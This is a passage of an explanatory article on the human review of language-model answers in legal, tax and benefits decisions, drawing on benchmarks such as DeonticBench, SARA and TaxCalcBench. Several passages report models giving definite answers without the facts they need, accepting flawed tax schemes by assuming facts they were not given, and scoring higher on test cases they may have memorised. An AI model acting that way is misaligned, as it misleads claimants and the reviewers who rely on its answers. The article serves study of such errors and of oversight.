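# Human review of language-model answers in legal, tax and benefits decisions

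## What the warning against relying on model answers means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer questions about tax, benefits, immigration and housing law. Some people ask about their own problems, while officials, judges and advisers ask about other people's cases. A wrong answer can cause someone to lose money, a home or the right to stay in a country, so researchers who test models on these questions often call for human review. In human review, a person with the authority to change the model's answer checks it before it takes effect.

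*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains a typical warning. The paper presents a benchmark (a set of test questions with known answers) of 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Its three-sentence ethics statement makes three claims that have quite different grounds, though they are easy to read as a single caution.

DeonticBench's warning includes the claim that errors "can cause harm if systems are deployed without appropriate human oversight". Evidence can count for or against this claim. The amount of harm depends on how often models err, how serious the errors are, and whether a human reviewer would notice them. DeonticBench provides evidence only about the error rate. Its tests of the models involve no human reviewers, so it assumes the value of oversight. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet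 4.5, also date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

Another claim limits the use of the release, which is "strictly for research and evaluation purposes, not for operational decision-making". This covers the questions, the reference answers and the programs, written in the logic language Prolog, that compute those answers. A housing office that built a tenant helpline on those programs would be ignoring the researchers' wishes, though whether it would be breaking any law is a separate question. The restriction doesn't apply to the models tested on the benchmark, so a housing office could pay OpenAI for GPT-5.2 and ask it about evictions without going against those wishes.

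The remaining claim is that nobody should treat model outputs as professional legal, tax or policy advice. Professional advice is a recommendation on a particular person's case from someone who is qualified, licensed where required, and responsible for the recommendation. A chatbot's calculation of a tax bill isn't advice in this sense, even if it is correct, because no qualified person is responsible for it. If an accountant gets the same bill wrong, the client has still received professional advice, though bad, and can complain to the accountant.

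The distinction matters because models improve. A model that never made a mistake in tax law would greatly weaken the claim about harm but would not affect the claim about advice. Two months after DeonticBench, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) went further in *DAR*, cautioning against using current models as autonomous decision-makers in law or tax. They called the systems they had tested unsuitable substitutes for qualified professionals, citing the models' partial accuracy. That warning will weaken as models become more accurate, so keeping professionals involved permanently would need another justification.

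### Whose case it is, and who can catch an error

*Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of legal AI by user (judge, lawyer or member of the public) and by purpose. The purpose may be a task, such as summarising rulings, or a judgment, such as whether someone is liable. For human review, a cruder distinction based on whose case it is is mostly enough. In *self-help*, a person asks a model what to do about their own case. In *casework*, an official, judge or adviser uses a model to prepare a determination about someone else.

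When people use a language model for self-help, only they are in a position to catch its errors, and they usually can't. Koenecke and colleagues compare a legal question with a request for the best restaurants in town. A diner can check the list against experience or other reviews, but someone facing eviction has probably never faced one before and has no training to judge whether the answer is plausible.

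The person asking knows the facts better than anyone but may not know which ones matter. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026), a lawyer's account of clients who arrive with chatbot printouts, gives the example of a business owner who asks a chatbot whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. The chatbot may find the right paragraph of the contract, but a lawyer would also ask what she told the supplier when she learned of the delay. She could answer immediately, but she may not think to mention it unless asked.

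She also bears the loss if the answer is wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), which helps taxpayers from within the US tax agency, reminds them that they are ultimately responsible for what is on their returns, whatever software they used. In England and Wales, a solicitor's client is protected by professional oversight and an established complaints process, while a person who uses an AI legal tool directly may have neither, according to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*. It is also unclear whom that person could hold responsible. The experts whom Keating and Gosling (2026) interviewed for *AI in Legal Services* thought it might be the developer, the law firm, the platform or the user.

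Casework is safer in one respect, because a professional can check the model's draft. Koenecke and colleagues compare a model that summarises documents for a lawyer to a summer associate not yet admitted to practice, whose work a partner can correct. The risks they list for judges and lawyers are relying too much on the tool and losing their own skills. But unlike the tenant, the official knows the rules and has only the facts in the file. The person who could correct those facts may never see the model's draft or know that it exists.

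The two settings overlap. Davies describes clients who send 20 pages of AI research with a single question, then pay for the lawyer to check it. A chatbot might, for instance, cite a Tennessee ruling to someone facing a charge in Kansas. People also ask chatbots to check their lawyers' work. One participant in a British study was unimpressed to learn this way that a solicitor had verified a building's height on Google Maps.

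### How many people ask

About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*. Legal use is harder to measure. The best figure comes from the British study described in JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026 and asked what they had done about real disputes. Of the 1,428 who had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

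Only 6% of these chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. But those sources include search engines and relatives, which are not much of a check on a point of law. Chatbot users were also less likely than others to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), though they were somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline.

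For JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), 77 people shared their AI conversations. The sample questions include one from a tenant whose landlord wanted the whole deposit and another from a person who had just received a text from a bailiff and needed a script for the phone call. The charity's list of common topics includes housing and debt, but not benefits or immigration.

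Other surveys asked looser questions and found higher numbers. Davies cites a 2026 survey by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, in which nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question and 46% said they would ask it before contacting a lawyer. *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports a British survey of 2,000 people by the comparison website Uswitch, in which 39% said they would consider using AI instead of a solicitor. More worryingly, 18% in the same survey had actually made a personal decision on a chatbot's advice alone, though that figure covers decisions of every kind, not just legal ones.

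More people are clearly using AI for their taxes, but estimates of how many vary. OpenAI counted four times as many tax-related queries on ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to GovTech's *How often did Americans turn to AI for help with their taxes*, though one person can send many queries. The software company Adobe found that 26% of the US workers it surveyed used AI for their 2025 returns, up from 11% the year before. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* reported this as 26% of "people". A survey by the data firm Qlik found that 11% of those who filed used chatbots, according to MoneyLion's *How AI Is Changing the Way Americans File Taxes*. Either percentage would amount to millions of returns. The gap may come from whom each firm asked and what it counted as AI.

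The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted triage, advice or decisions in a UK justice setting affected the individual concerned. Existing evaluations look at the staff who operate the systems, and rely on the staff's own reports of time saved and satisfaction with the output.

### The basic terms

Presumptuousness is a fault in the model, which gives a definite answer without a fact it needs, while overreliance is a fault in the person, who accepts a wrong answer. They often occur together, but a careful caseworker can reject a presumptuous answer, and a careless one can accept a wrong answer from a model that had all the facts it needed.

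| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model answer | Text or a calculation that a language model produces in reply to a question about a person's case | Tax: a chatbot's figure for what a freelancer owes this year |
| Determination | A decision that settles a person's tax, benefit, immigration status, tenancy or legal claim | Benefits: an agency's decision to end a disability payment |
| Professional advice | A recommendation on a particular person's case from someone qualified, and where required licensed, who answers for it | Immigration: a lawyer tells a client to appeal a refusal instead of applying again |
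| Human review | A check of a model answer, before it takes effect, by a person with the authority to change it | Benefits: a caseworker reads a draft refusal and can turn it into an award |
| Rule application, or deontic reasoning | Working out what written rules imply for given facts | Tax: whether section 151(a) gives Alice a $4,000 exemption for 2015 |
| Deferral | Withholding a determination and asking for more facts or passing the case to a person | Immigration: an appeals office sends a case back because evidence is missing |
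| Presumptuousness | Giving a definite determination although facts needed to reach it are missing | Housing: a model declares an eviction notice invalid without knowing the date of service |
| Overreliance | Accepting a model answer that is wrong | Tax: a taxpayer claims a deduction that a chatbot invented |
| Underreliance | Rejecting a model answer that is right | Benefits: a caseworker overrides a model that has correctly found a claimant eligible |
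| Research-only release | Publication of a dataset or model with a statement or licence that limits it to research and evaluation | Housing: a university shares test questions on eviction law and rules out their use in real cases |
| Usage policy | A model company's rules on what its customers may do with its models | Immigration: a company forbids customers to let its model refuse a visa unchecked |
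| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions | Benefits: an agency argues from test results that a model may sort claims if staff decide every refusal |

Most tests of models handle deferral poorly. Appeals offices often defer by remanding a case (sending it back) when evidence is missing or the original office made a procedural error. DeonticBench labels its immigration appeals only as accepted or dismissed, and Dou and colleagues count a remand as accepted, so a model cannot earn credit for answering that a case isn't ready to be decided.

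### Where a person can step in

"Human oversight" covers at least three arrangements, and they catch different mistakes. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to draft a thousand decisions a week.

The agency could have a caseworker read every draft before the letter goes out. This arrangement, review of every case, is the most expensive, but it is the only one that always meets the table's definition of human review. It can stop an isolated error before it harms anyone, if the caseworker notices it.

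The agency could instead let the letters go out automatically while a supervisor watches the refusal rate, reads a sample of files and has the power to halt the system or reverse a decision. This kind of monitoring suits errors that repeat. If the model misreads the savings limit, the supervisor will see refusals jump, but probably nobody will notice if it misreads one claimant's bank statement.

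An appeal after the decision depends on the claimant to start it. The claimant must know that something is wrong, know that they can appeal, and file in time. Appeals rarely uncover errors in the claimant's favour. A successful appeal also doesn't undo all the harm. For example, a tenant who wins after being evicted has already had to move out.

Appeals do correct some decisions. Dou and colleagues collected 6,483 US immigration appeal decisions from 2022 to 2025 to build their test, and about a fifth ended in approval or a remand. But that figure leaves out everyone who had grounds to appeal and didn't.

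The public wants a person involved in the process but hasn't settled where. Keating and Gosling, who ran workshops, an online community and a survey of 1,000 people for the Legal Services Board, list "some level of human oversight" among the conditions on which people would accept AI in legal services. The others are a minimum guarantee of accuracy, no consequential action without informed consent, redress for harm, and protection of personal information. Keating and Gosling also point out that meeting expectations on accuracy and oversight makes it harder to keep the tools cheap, and their low price is a large part of their appeal. The DeonticBench statement's phrase "appropriate human oversight" also leaves open where a person should be involved.

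### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and the software picks one, repeating until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training. Koenecke and colleagues explain that developers first train a model on vast collections of general text, some of it legal, and then on narrower material for particular tasks; the product built around the model may add instructions and filter inputs and outputs. Generating text this way does not require looking up the statute, so a sentence about a repealed rule can be as fluent as one about the rule in force. This is part of why lay readers have such trouble telling them apart.

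The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of statutes or rulings and gives the model the relevant passages, or the model runs the searches itself. The model then works from the actual wording, and the reader gets a source to check. Retrieval can still return the wrong passage. Koenecke and colleagues note that a ruling can closely match the language of a query and be useless because a later court overruled it. Davies cites a study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in which three specialised legal research tools gave incorrect or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of the test questions. Those were earlier tools, and current ones may well do better. The model also has to use the text correctly once it has been found. When Dou, Jurayj and colleagues let models search a statute on demand instead of reading it whole, the strongest models they tested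 got better at calculating tax, and weaker ones got worse.

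## How a model applies a rule to a case, and where it fails

Even with the right statute, a model must find the provision that governs the question, read the definitions and exceptions that go with it, extract the relevant facts, do any arithmetic and state the result. An error at any of these steps can make the answer wrong, and the answer alone rarely shows which step went wrong.

### A worked tax case

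*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduces SARA, a test built from nine sections of the US tax code. The test leaves out highly specific rules, such as those for sailors, and keeps the original numbering. The dollar amounts are out of date, so the answers don't match a real tax bill, but the law's awkward structure is intact.

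Suppose Alice's husband died in February 2016. She hasn't remarried, and in 2017 she pays for the home where she lives with her teenage son, whom she supports. Her taxable income for 2017, after deductions, is $50,000. How much income tax does she owe under SARA's version of the code?

Section 1 imposes the income tax through several rate schedules. Section 1(a) applies to married couples filing jointly and to surviving spouses, while section 1(c) applies to most single people. Computing Alice's tax therefore requires knowing her filing status.

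The tax code defines a "surviving spouse" as someone whose husband or wife died in either of the two previous years, who hasn't remarried, and who keeps up a home for a dependent child. "Dependent" has its own definition in section 152, with conditions on the child's age, home and financial support. So a person's tax rate can depend on where their child lives.

Alice meets the conditions, so section 1(a) applies. On income between $36,900 and $89,150, the tax is $5,535 plus 28% of the amount over $36,900:

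$5,535 + 28% × ($50,000 − $36,900) = $9,203

Now suppose the model overlooks the son. Alice then looks like an ordinary single person, and the model turns to section 1(c). On income between $22,100 and $53,500, the tax there is $3,315 plus 28% of the amount over $22,100:

$3,315 + 28% × ($50,000 − $22,100) = $11,127

One missed fact costs Alice $1,924. The real cost would be higher, because a single person also gets a smaller standard deduction. A reviewer who checked only the citation and the arithmetic would find nothing wrong, since section 1(c) exists and the sum is correct.

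This is a shortened version of a case in DeonticBench, the benchmark cited at the start of the previous section. In the full case, Alice earns $236,422 and also hires six farm workers for about three weeks, paying each of them $5,012. Employers owe a separate 6% unemployment tax on such wages. That tax accounts for about $1,804 of the $68,844 in the answer key, so a model that calculates only Alice's income tax gets the case wrong.

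Tax law is full of these connections. Holzenberger and colleagues counted 34 subsections in SARA that explicitly cite another section, and 44 that depend on another section without mentioning it. For example, section 151(a) lets people deduct exemptions when computing "taxable income", but section 63 defines that term. Fifty provisions contain an exception or an instruction to substitute one figure for another.

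Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the statute and every case by hand into Prolog, and their program answered all the cases correctly. So the problems have definite answers, and ordinary software can reach them once someone has encoded the rules and the facts. But the encoding required experts, and a small mistake in it can make the result badly wrong.

### What DeonticBench measured

DeonticBench tests whether language models can do that encoding themselves or answer correctly without it. Of its 6,232 tasks, 5,314 are yes-or-no questions about state housing law, such as whether eviction cases in Michigan start in municipal court. Another 376 are SARA tax problems, of which 100 ask for an amount and 276 ask whether a statement about the case is true. The rest are 300 problems on American Airlines baggage fees and 242 immigration appeals. The model receives the relevant rules with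 each question, so it has to apply them but doesn't have to find them.

Dou and colleagues had the models answer in two ways. In direct answering, the model reasons in ordinary language and gives a result. In the second method, the model writes a Prolog program that encodes the rules and facts, and separate software runs it. For some runs, the researchers also gave the models worked examples of such programs.

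The main scores cover only hard subsets. To choose them, Dou and colleagues had three models (o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each write two programs for every task. A task became a candidate if any of the six programs failed. Reviewers then removed noisy or ambiguous tasks, and the researchers kept some of the rest as the hard subsets.

The table shows the best result among eight general-purpose models. For amounts of money, the score is the percentage of answers within $1 of the correct amount. For yes-or-no tasks, it is macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the two possible answers so that a model can't score well by always giving the more common one. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

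| Task | Hard cases | Best direct answers | Best generated programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35 of 100 | 41.2 (25.7–57.1), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4 (28.6–60.0), o3 |
| Baggage fees | 80 of 300 | 37.8 (26.3–48.7), o3 | 90.8 (83.8–96.3), o3 |
| Tax, yes or no | 30 of 276 | 70.0 (53.0–85.6), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.7 (34.4–70.9), Kimi K2 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 of 242 | 71.5 (55.1–88.1), GPT-5.1 | 65.9 (47.6–83.7), GPT-5.1 |
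| Housing | 78 of 5,314 | 32.1 (24.0–41.5), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.8 (36.0–57.9), GPT-5.1 |

The paper's abstract gives 46.6 as the best housing score, but its results table has 46.8. An appendix also reports that a coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored slightly higher on tax owed (45.8%) and baggage fees (95.5%). These small differences don't mean much. With only 35 tax cases, the interval around o3's score runs from under a third to 60%, and picking the best of many results slightly inflates all of these scores.

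Programs beat prose reasoning on baggage fees by too wide a margin to be chance. Passengers in these problems may check several bags, two of them free, and finding the lowest total means choosing the right two. A program can try every combination, while a model reasoning in prose tends to lose track of them. Programs did worse on the yes-or-no tax questions, but that comparison isn't quite fair to them, because Dou and colleagues chose the hard cases from those on which program-writing had failed.

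Higher reasoning settings did not reliably help and sometimes lowered the tax scores. Dou and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the reference programs. The trained model improved on yes-or-no questions but still got fewer than 10% of the hard tax amounts right.

### Which step goes wrong

Dou and colleagues then compared the models' programs with the reference programs for the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. In the table below, the number before each slash is for runs with worked examples, and the number after it is for runs without them.

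| Task | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Arithmetic or thresholds | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 31% / 35% | 42% / 52% | 22% / 13% | 6% / none |
| Tax, yes or no | 55% / 47% | 45% / 42% | none / 12% | none |
| Baggage fees | none / 12% | none / 6% | 100% / 75% | none / 7% |
| Housing | 96.8% / 93.5% | none | none | 3.2% / 6.5% |
| Immigration appeals | 42.6% / 77.3% | 11.5% / none | none | 42.3% / 22.7% |

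The most common error in the tax calculations, as in Alice's case, was that the model had the correct rule but encoded the wrong filing status or missed a dependant. Housing questions contain hardly any facts, so nearly every error there came from applying the wrong provision or misreading the right one.

Who should check the answer depends on which error is likely, and a review that doesn't match the reviewer to the error may catch very little. Alice could spot that a calculation ignores her son if the model lists the facts it used, but she probably couldn't spot that it relied on the wrong subsection. A housing lawyer could spot the wrong subsection, but would have no way of noticing that the son was left out if he isn't in the file.

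Some of the housing answers scored as wrong may also not be clearly wrong. For the Michigan question of whether eviction cases start in municipal court, the answer key has "yes". The statute gives jurisdiction over evictions to district courts, municipal courts and one Detroit court, and specifies the municipal court where there is no working district court. A careful lawyer might prefer to answer "in some places", which the format doesn't allow.

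DeonticBench also reports "abstentions", a misleading name for outputs that the scoring software couldn't use, such as a program that crashed or an answer in the wrong format. Dou and colleagues count them as errors. They are not deferrals, in which a model declines to answer because it lacks a fact or a person should take over. Unusable outputs may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.2 on immigration appeals when answering directly but about 63 when writing programs. The lower score is so far below guessing that bad legal reasoning alone is unlikely to explain it.

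Programs produced more of these unusable outputs than direct answering did, but fewer wrong answers. A crash is better than a wrong answer for anyone relying on the result, because they can't mistake it for the amount of tax owed.

### Why a hard-subset score is not an error rate

The 44.4% applies only to the 35 hard cases in a set of 100, so it doesn't mean that models get most tax cases wrong. If o3 had solved all the other 65, its overall score would have been about 80%.

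Models score much higher on the full question sets than on the hard subsets. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 got 82% of SARA's calculation problems right when answering directly. In DeonticBench, the same model, also answering directly, got 15.9% of the hard ones right. The difference is even greater for housing, where the hard subset is 1.5% of the questions. The best score on that subset, 46.8, is below the 50 or so that random guessing would earn on an evenly split set, because the researchers selected questions that models had got wrong.

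Even a score on the whole SARA set doesn't measure how often a model would get ordinary taxpayers' cases wrong. Holzenberger and colleagues wrote cases to cover each subsection, then made the calculation problems by randomly combining pairs of those cases, which produced unusual situations such as a widow with six farm workers. Most real cases are more routine, but real people also leave out facts that SARA's descriptions include.

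A model's score also depends on the test conditions. In *DAR*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, GPT-5.1 answered the hard tax cases directly and scored 54.3%, more than three times its score in the original paper, presumably because the prompts or settings differed. An agency that uses a published score to estimate its own system's accuracy could greatly overestimate or underestimate it.

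### Letting the model search the statute

In *DAR*, Dou and colleagues put the statute in a file that the models could search as needed with ordinary command-line tools. The models could also run Python code to do arithmetic. Each task had a ten-minute limit.

Terminus-KIRA, the best set-up for the leading models, raised GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax calculations from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%. The score of a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%. Dou and colleagues conclude that the tools amplify a model's existing ability, so a weak model only spends longer reaching a wrong answer.

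The paper's own results don't fully support that conclusion. A much larger open model from the same family, Qwen3.5-397B, rose from 53% to 77%, the highest score in the paper on these calculations. Open models also ran out of time in a quarter of their Terminus-KIRA trials, compared with under 2% for the commercial ones, so some of the apparent bad judgement was slowness. Qwen3.5-35B scored 37% with a different set of tools, Claude Code, slightly better than with none.

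It is also unclear how much of the gain came from searching, because access to Python may have helped at least as much as access to the text. GPT-5.2 didn't improve on yes-or-no questions about the same tax statute, which require less calculation, and its score on immigration appeals fell from 78 to 71. The GPT models in this experiment ran with their reasoning setting switched off, so they could probably have scored higher even at the time.

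### When the model has seen the test

SARA has been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on its cases. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this with a multiple-choice quiz. They gave each model a SARA case in its original wording, three paraphrases and the option "none of the above", and asked which matched the dataset. A model that was not trained on SARA should do no better than chance. Because models tend to pick certain positions in a list more often than others, the researchers first ran the quiz with paraphrases only, then put the original in the position the model had picked least often.

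On a scale corrected for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.2 about 67%, and the older GPT-4o about 25%. A model can recognise a text without remembering its answer, so the researchers also changed the test by altering the dollar amounts and dates in the statute, the figures in the cases, or both, and recomputing the correct answers.

Accuracy fell most on the yes-or-no questions that involve calculation. With both the rules and the cases changed, GPT-5 dropped from 98% to 73% and Gemini 3 Pro from 99% to 75%. GPT-4.1, which had recognised much less of the original, rose from 80% to 84%. On problems where the answer is the amount of tax, GPT-5.1 fell from 82% to 66%.

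Memory is a plausible cause but perhaps not the only one. Many of the new false statements give a tax figure within 5% of the correct one, which may make them harder to reject than the old ones. Whatever the cause, the altered test is closer to real work because legislatures often change the figures. A model that does well only on the familiar version of a statute is of limited use to an agency once new figures take effect.

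The drop nearly vanished when Kordjamshidi and colleagues had the models translate only the facts of each case into Prolog and used Holzenberger's hand-written rules for the law, with the altered figures where needed. GPT-5 then scored 95% on both versions of the yes-or-no questions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 98%. In DeonticBench, by contrast, the model must encode the statute too. It seems much safer to have people encode the rules once and leave the model to read the cases, at least when the rules are precise enough to encode.

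### Finding the law in fifty states

DeonticBench and SARA supply the model with the relevant law, but in practice someone has to find it. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI research tools find the law on unemployment benefits. It uses 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a given rule. The answer key comes from the US Department of Labor, whose attorneys spend more than six months compiling it each year.

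Westlaw's AI survey tool answered 58% of the questions correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool built at Stanford by a team that included some of the same researchers, got 83%.

The two commercial products failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, with 596 false positives. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefit. The tool wrongly answered yes for 20 states, often because it misread a law about a different deduction, such as child support. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules that did exist. For 12 of 24 questions, its answer also changed when the researchers asked about three states at once instead of all fifty.

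STARA made subtler mistakes. Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula for claims that began before October 2000, and STARA reported it as the state's current method. It also missed rules whose wording didn't match its keyword filter. Because it searched only statutes, it missed rules that exist only in regulations.

When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives, they found that 135 were real provisions that the government's attorneys had missed. Correcting the answer key raises STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers didn't do the same full check for the commercial tools, so the 92% can't be fairly compared with their 58% and 64%. But in a sample of three questions, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were right, so a correction probably wouldn't raise its score much. A human reviewer who treated the official compilation as the truth would have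 changed many of STARA's right answers to wrong ones.

Older work on benefits also found that models struggled to keep up with the law. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested models available in 2024 on food assistance and Medicaid rules in seven US states. Answers about whether a particular income qualified got the lowest ratings for how current and state-specific they were, because the models struggled to give the right income limits. Models have trouble with law outside the United States too. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2025 or earlier on 115 questions from German university tax exams, and the best model earned 39% of the points.

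### What late-2026 models do better

All the scores so far are for models from 2024 to early 2026. Newer models are clearly better at tax, but how much better depends on what they are given.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a set of 51 tax returns. When it came out in July 2025, the best models computed fewer than a third of its federal returns correctly. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on returns from the same set. The models either computed each return themselves, with or without web search, or wrote a program for the tax forms, which then computed all the returns. The table gives the share of returns that were entirely correct, and its last column shows the results for the better of two repair methods.

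| Model | Direct answer | With web search | Program, first attempt | Program after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

Without tools, models improved surprisingly little in a year, partly because a tax return has many boxes and a single mistake makes the whole return wrong. GPT-6 filled in 83% of the boxes correctly but got only 38% of the returns entirely right. Web search helped a lot, probably because the returns were for 2025 and some of the rules were new that year.

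The main advance is having the model write programs. For each box on a tax form, the model writes a short function from the official instructions. Software runs the functions on practice returns with known answers, and the model rewrites any that give wrong results. The researchers then freeze the program and test it on new returns. GPT-6's program got all of the new returns right. The percentages appear to come from 50 returns for direct answers and 40 for programs, so the comparison may not be exact, but the gap is too large for this to explain.

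Han and colleagues caution that matching a finite set of returns doesn't prove that a program is right for every taxpayer. The program also takes the facts as given, so somebody still has to establish that Alice's son lives with her. But a tax expert can find a mistake in the code once and fix it for everyone, which isn't true of a mistake in a chatbot's reasoning about one return.

DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, tests something closer to the whole job. An agent (a model that works through a task using tools) must complete a 2025 federal return using official guidance, and must ask a simulated taxpayer for some of the facts. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome in 81.8% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of getting every important field right, at 64.0%. It made errors on the deduction for medical and dental costs at more than five times its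 average rate. An office that knew this could send returns with that deduction to a person and worry less about the rest.

The best models still fail fairly often on harder questions. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests models on research questions like those corporate tax associates handle, and an AI grader scores the answers against a checklist written by experts. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77.6%, which includes partial credit, but it met every item on the checklist for only 49.2% of the questions. The models did best on calculations, where Fable scored 88%, and worst on preparing filings and on working out which rules and rulings take precedence, where no model exceeded 74%.

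Results on shorter questions are similar. *TaxEval* contains more than 1,500 tax questions that experts wrote and double-checked, according to *Thomson* (2026), which uses part of the set. At the start of September, Muse Spark 1.2 had the top score on Vals AI's *TaxEval v2* (2026), at 80.4%.

Arithmetic used to cause a good share of the failures, but it is mostly a solved problem when a model has a calculator or writes code. Models still have trouble choosing the right rule. These newer tests cover only tax, so they give no direct evidence about housing, immigration or benefits. In DeonticBench, choosing the wrong rule was a bigger problem in housing and immigration than in the other areas tested.

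### Using a second model as the checker

The evidence on having a second model check the first model's answers is limited and not encouraging, although the check is cheap and an obvious thing to try.

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) changed one step in each of 36 known schemes for reducing tax so that the schemes could no longer work. They asked models whether each altered scheme was still "viable", meaning that a taxpayer could at least make a reasonable case for it. No expert would have accepted any of them, but OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. In earlier drafts of the test, the models had judged schemes to be workable by assuming facts they had not been given.

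When Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked whether the schemes were "correct", the same three models rejected all 36. The researchers had rewritten the altered steps until the models rejected every scheme, so this result doesn't show that the models reliably catch errors. The experiment does show that a small change in the question can make a model's checking less strict.

Those are 2025 models, and today's would probably do better. But better models may still make the same mistakes as each other, as a newer result from Vals AI suggests. One of its public questions requires a comparison of how New York and California credit business owners for tax that their firms have paid. Of 18 models from various companies, 11 failed on the same required point, about owners who receive New York credits from more than one firm. This is only one question, but if models tend to make the same mistakes, a second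 model used to check the first will often miss its errors.

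## Deciding when facts are missing

Nearly all the tests described so far give the model every fact it needs, though TaxLab is an exception. Real cases rarely come with all the facts. A worker who applies for unemployment benefits knows that she quit over a pay cut, but she may not know that it matters whether her colleagues took the same cut.

A model that approves or refuses her claim without finding out is presumptuous, even if its answer happens to be right, because nobody could properly decide the case yet. This differs from overconfidence, in which a model has the facts but is too sure of its conclusion. To catch presumptuousness, a reviewer has to notice that a fact is missing.

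### Why most tests hide the problem

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks measure the best a model can do, because lawyers have already prepared the questions by ordering the relevant facts and cutting the irrelevant ones, which is a large part of a lawyer's job. Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which lay people and lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts for a mock online court. The lay people were worse at reporting the legally important details, and retired judges who didn't know who had written what generally rated the lay people's claims lower.

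Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, measured how often people leave out key details when they describe a dispute to a legal assistant. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, read about real Chinese civil disputes, spending two minutes on each, and then wrote to the assistant from memory to ask whether the claim would succeed. The outcome of each dispute depended on two key details. The law students included 87% of these details and the others 68%, although the two groups' messages were similar in length. About 44% of the lay messages lacked at least one of the details, compared with 21% of the law students' messages.

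The students were recalling a stranger's dispute, so some of this was forgetting. Real claimants remember their own cases better, but they have reasons to leave things out. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese test of legal consultation, allows for users who hide facts that hurt their case.

Answer keys make the problem worse when they give no credit for deferral, as with DeonticBench's remanded appeals. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine tests of rule application and found one where this happens by accident. LegalBench, a widely used collection of legal tasks, includes a version of a SARA tax question that omits the table of tax rates but keeps the original answer, so a model that pointed out the omission would be marked wrong.

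In ShARC, an older test, a request for clarification can be the right answer. But Xiao and Cai found two ShARC records with identical text where the answer key gives "No" for one and a request for clarification for the other.

Developers who train models to do well on tests that don't let them withhold an answer are probably rewarding guessing. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 finding that extra training in reasoning made models an average of 24% worse at withholding answers.

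### A pay cut in Colorado

The most detailed study of the problem, *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), comes from Stanford. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department, which let them use its internal training guide for adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims.

In one example, an employer cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, calling the cut permanent and blaming budget constraints. The worker quits within a week of the cut taking effect. Similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38 an hour. The question is whether the worker is eligible for benefits.

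Colorado requires that the pay cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected to the new pay and did not accept it. The new rate is 29% lower than the old one and $7 below the bottom of the local range, which makes the cut look unreasonable. But an adjudicator would still need to ask many questions to cover the factors listed in the guide.

| What the adjudicator must consider | What the case description contains | What the adjudicator would still ask |
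|---|---|---|
| Whether the employer cut one person's pay or everyone's | Nothing | Did others in the same job get the same cut? |
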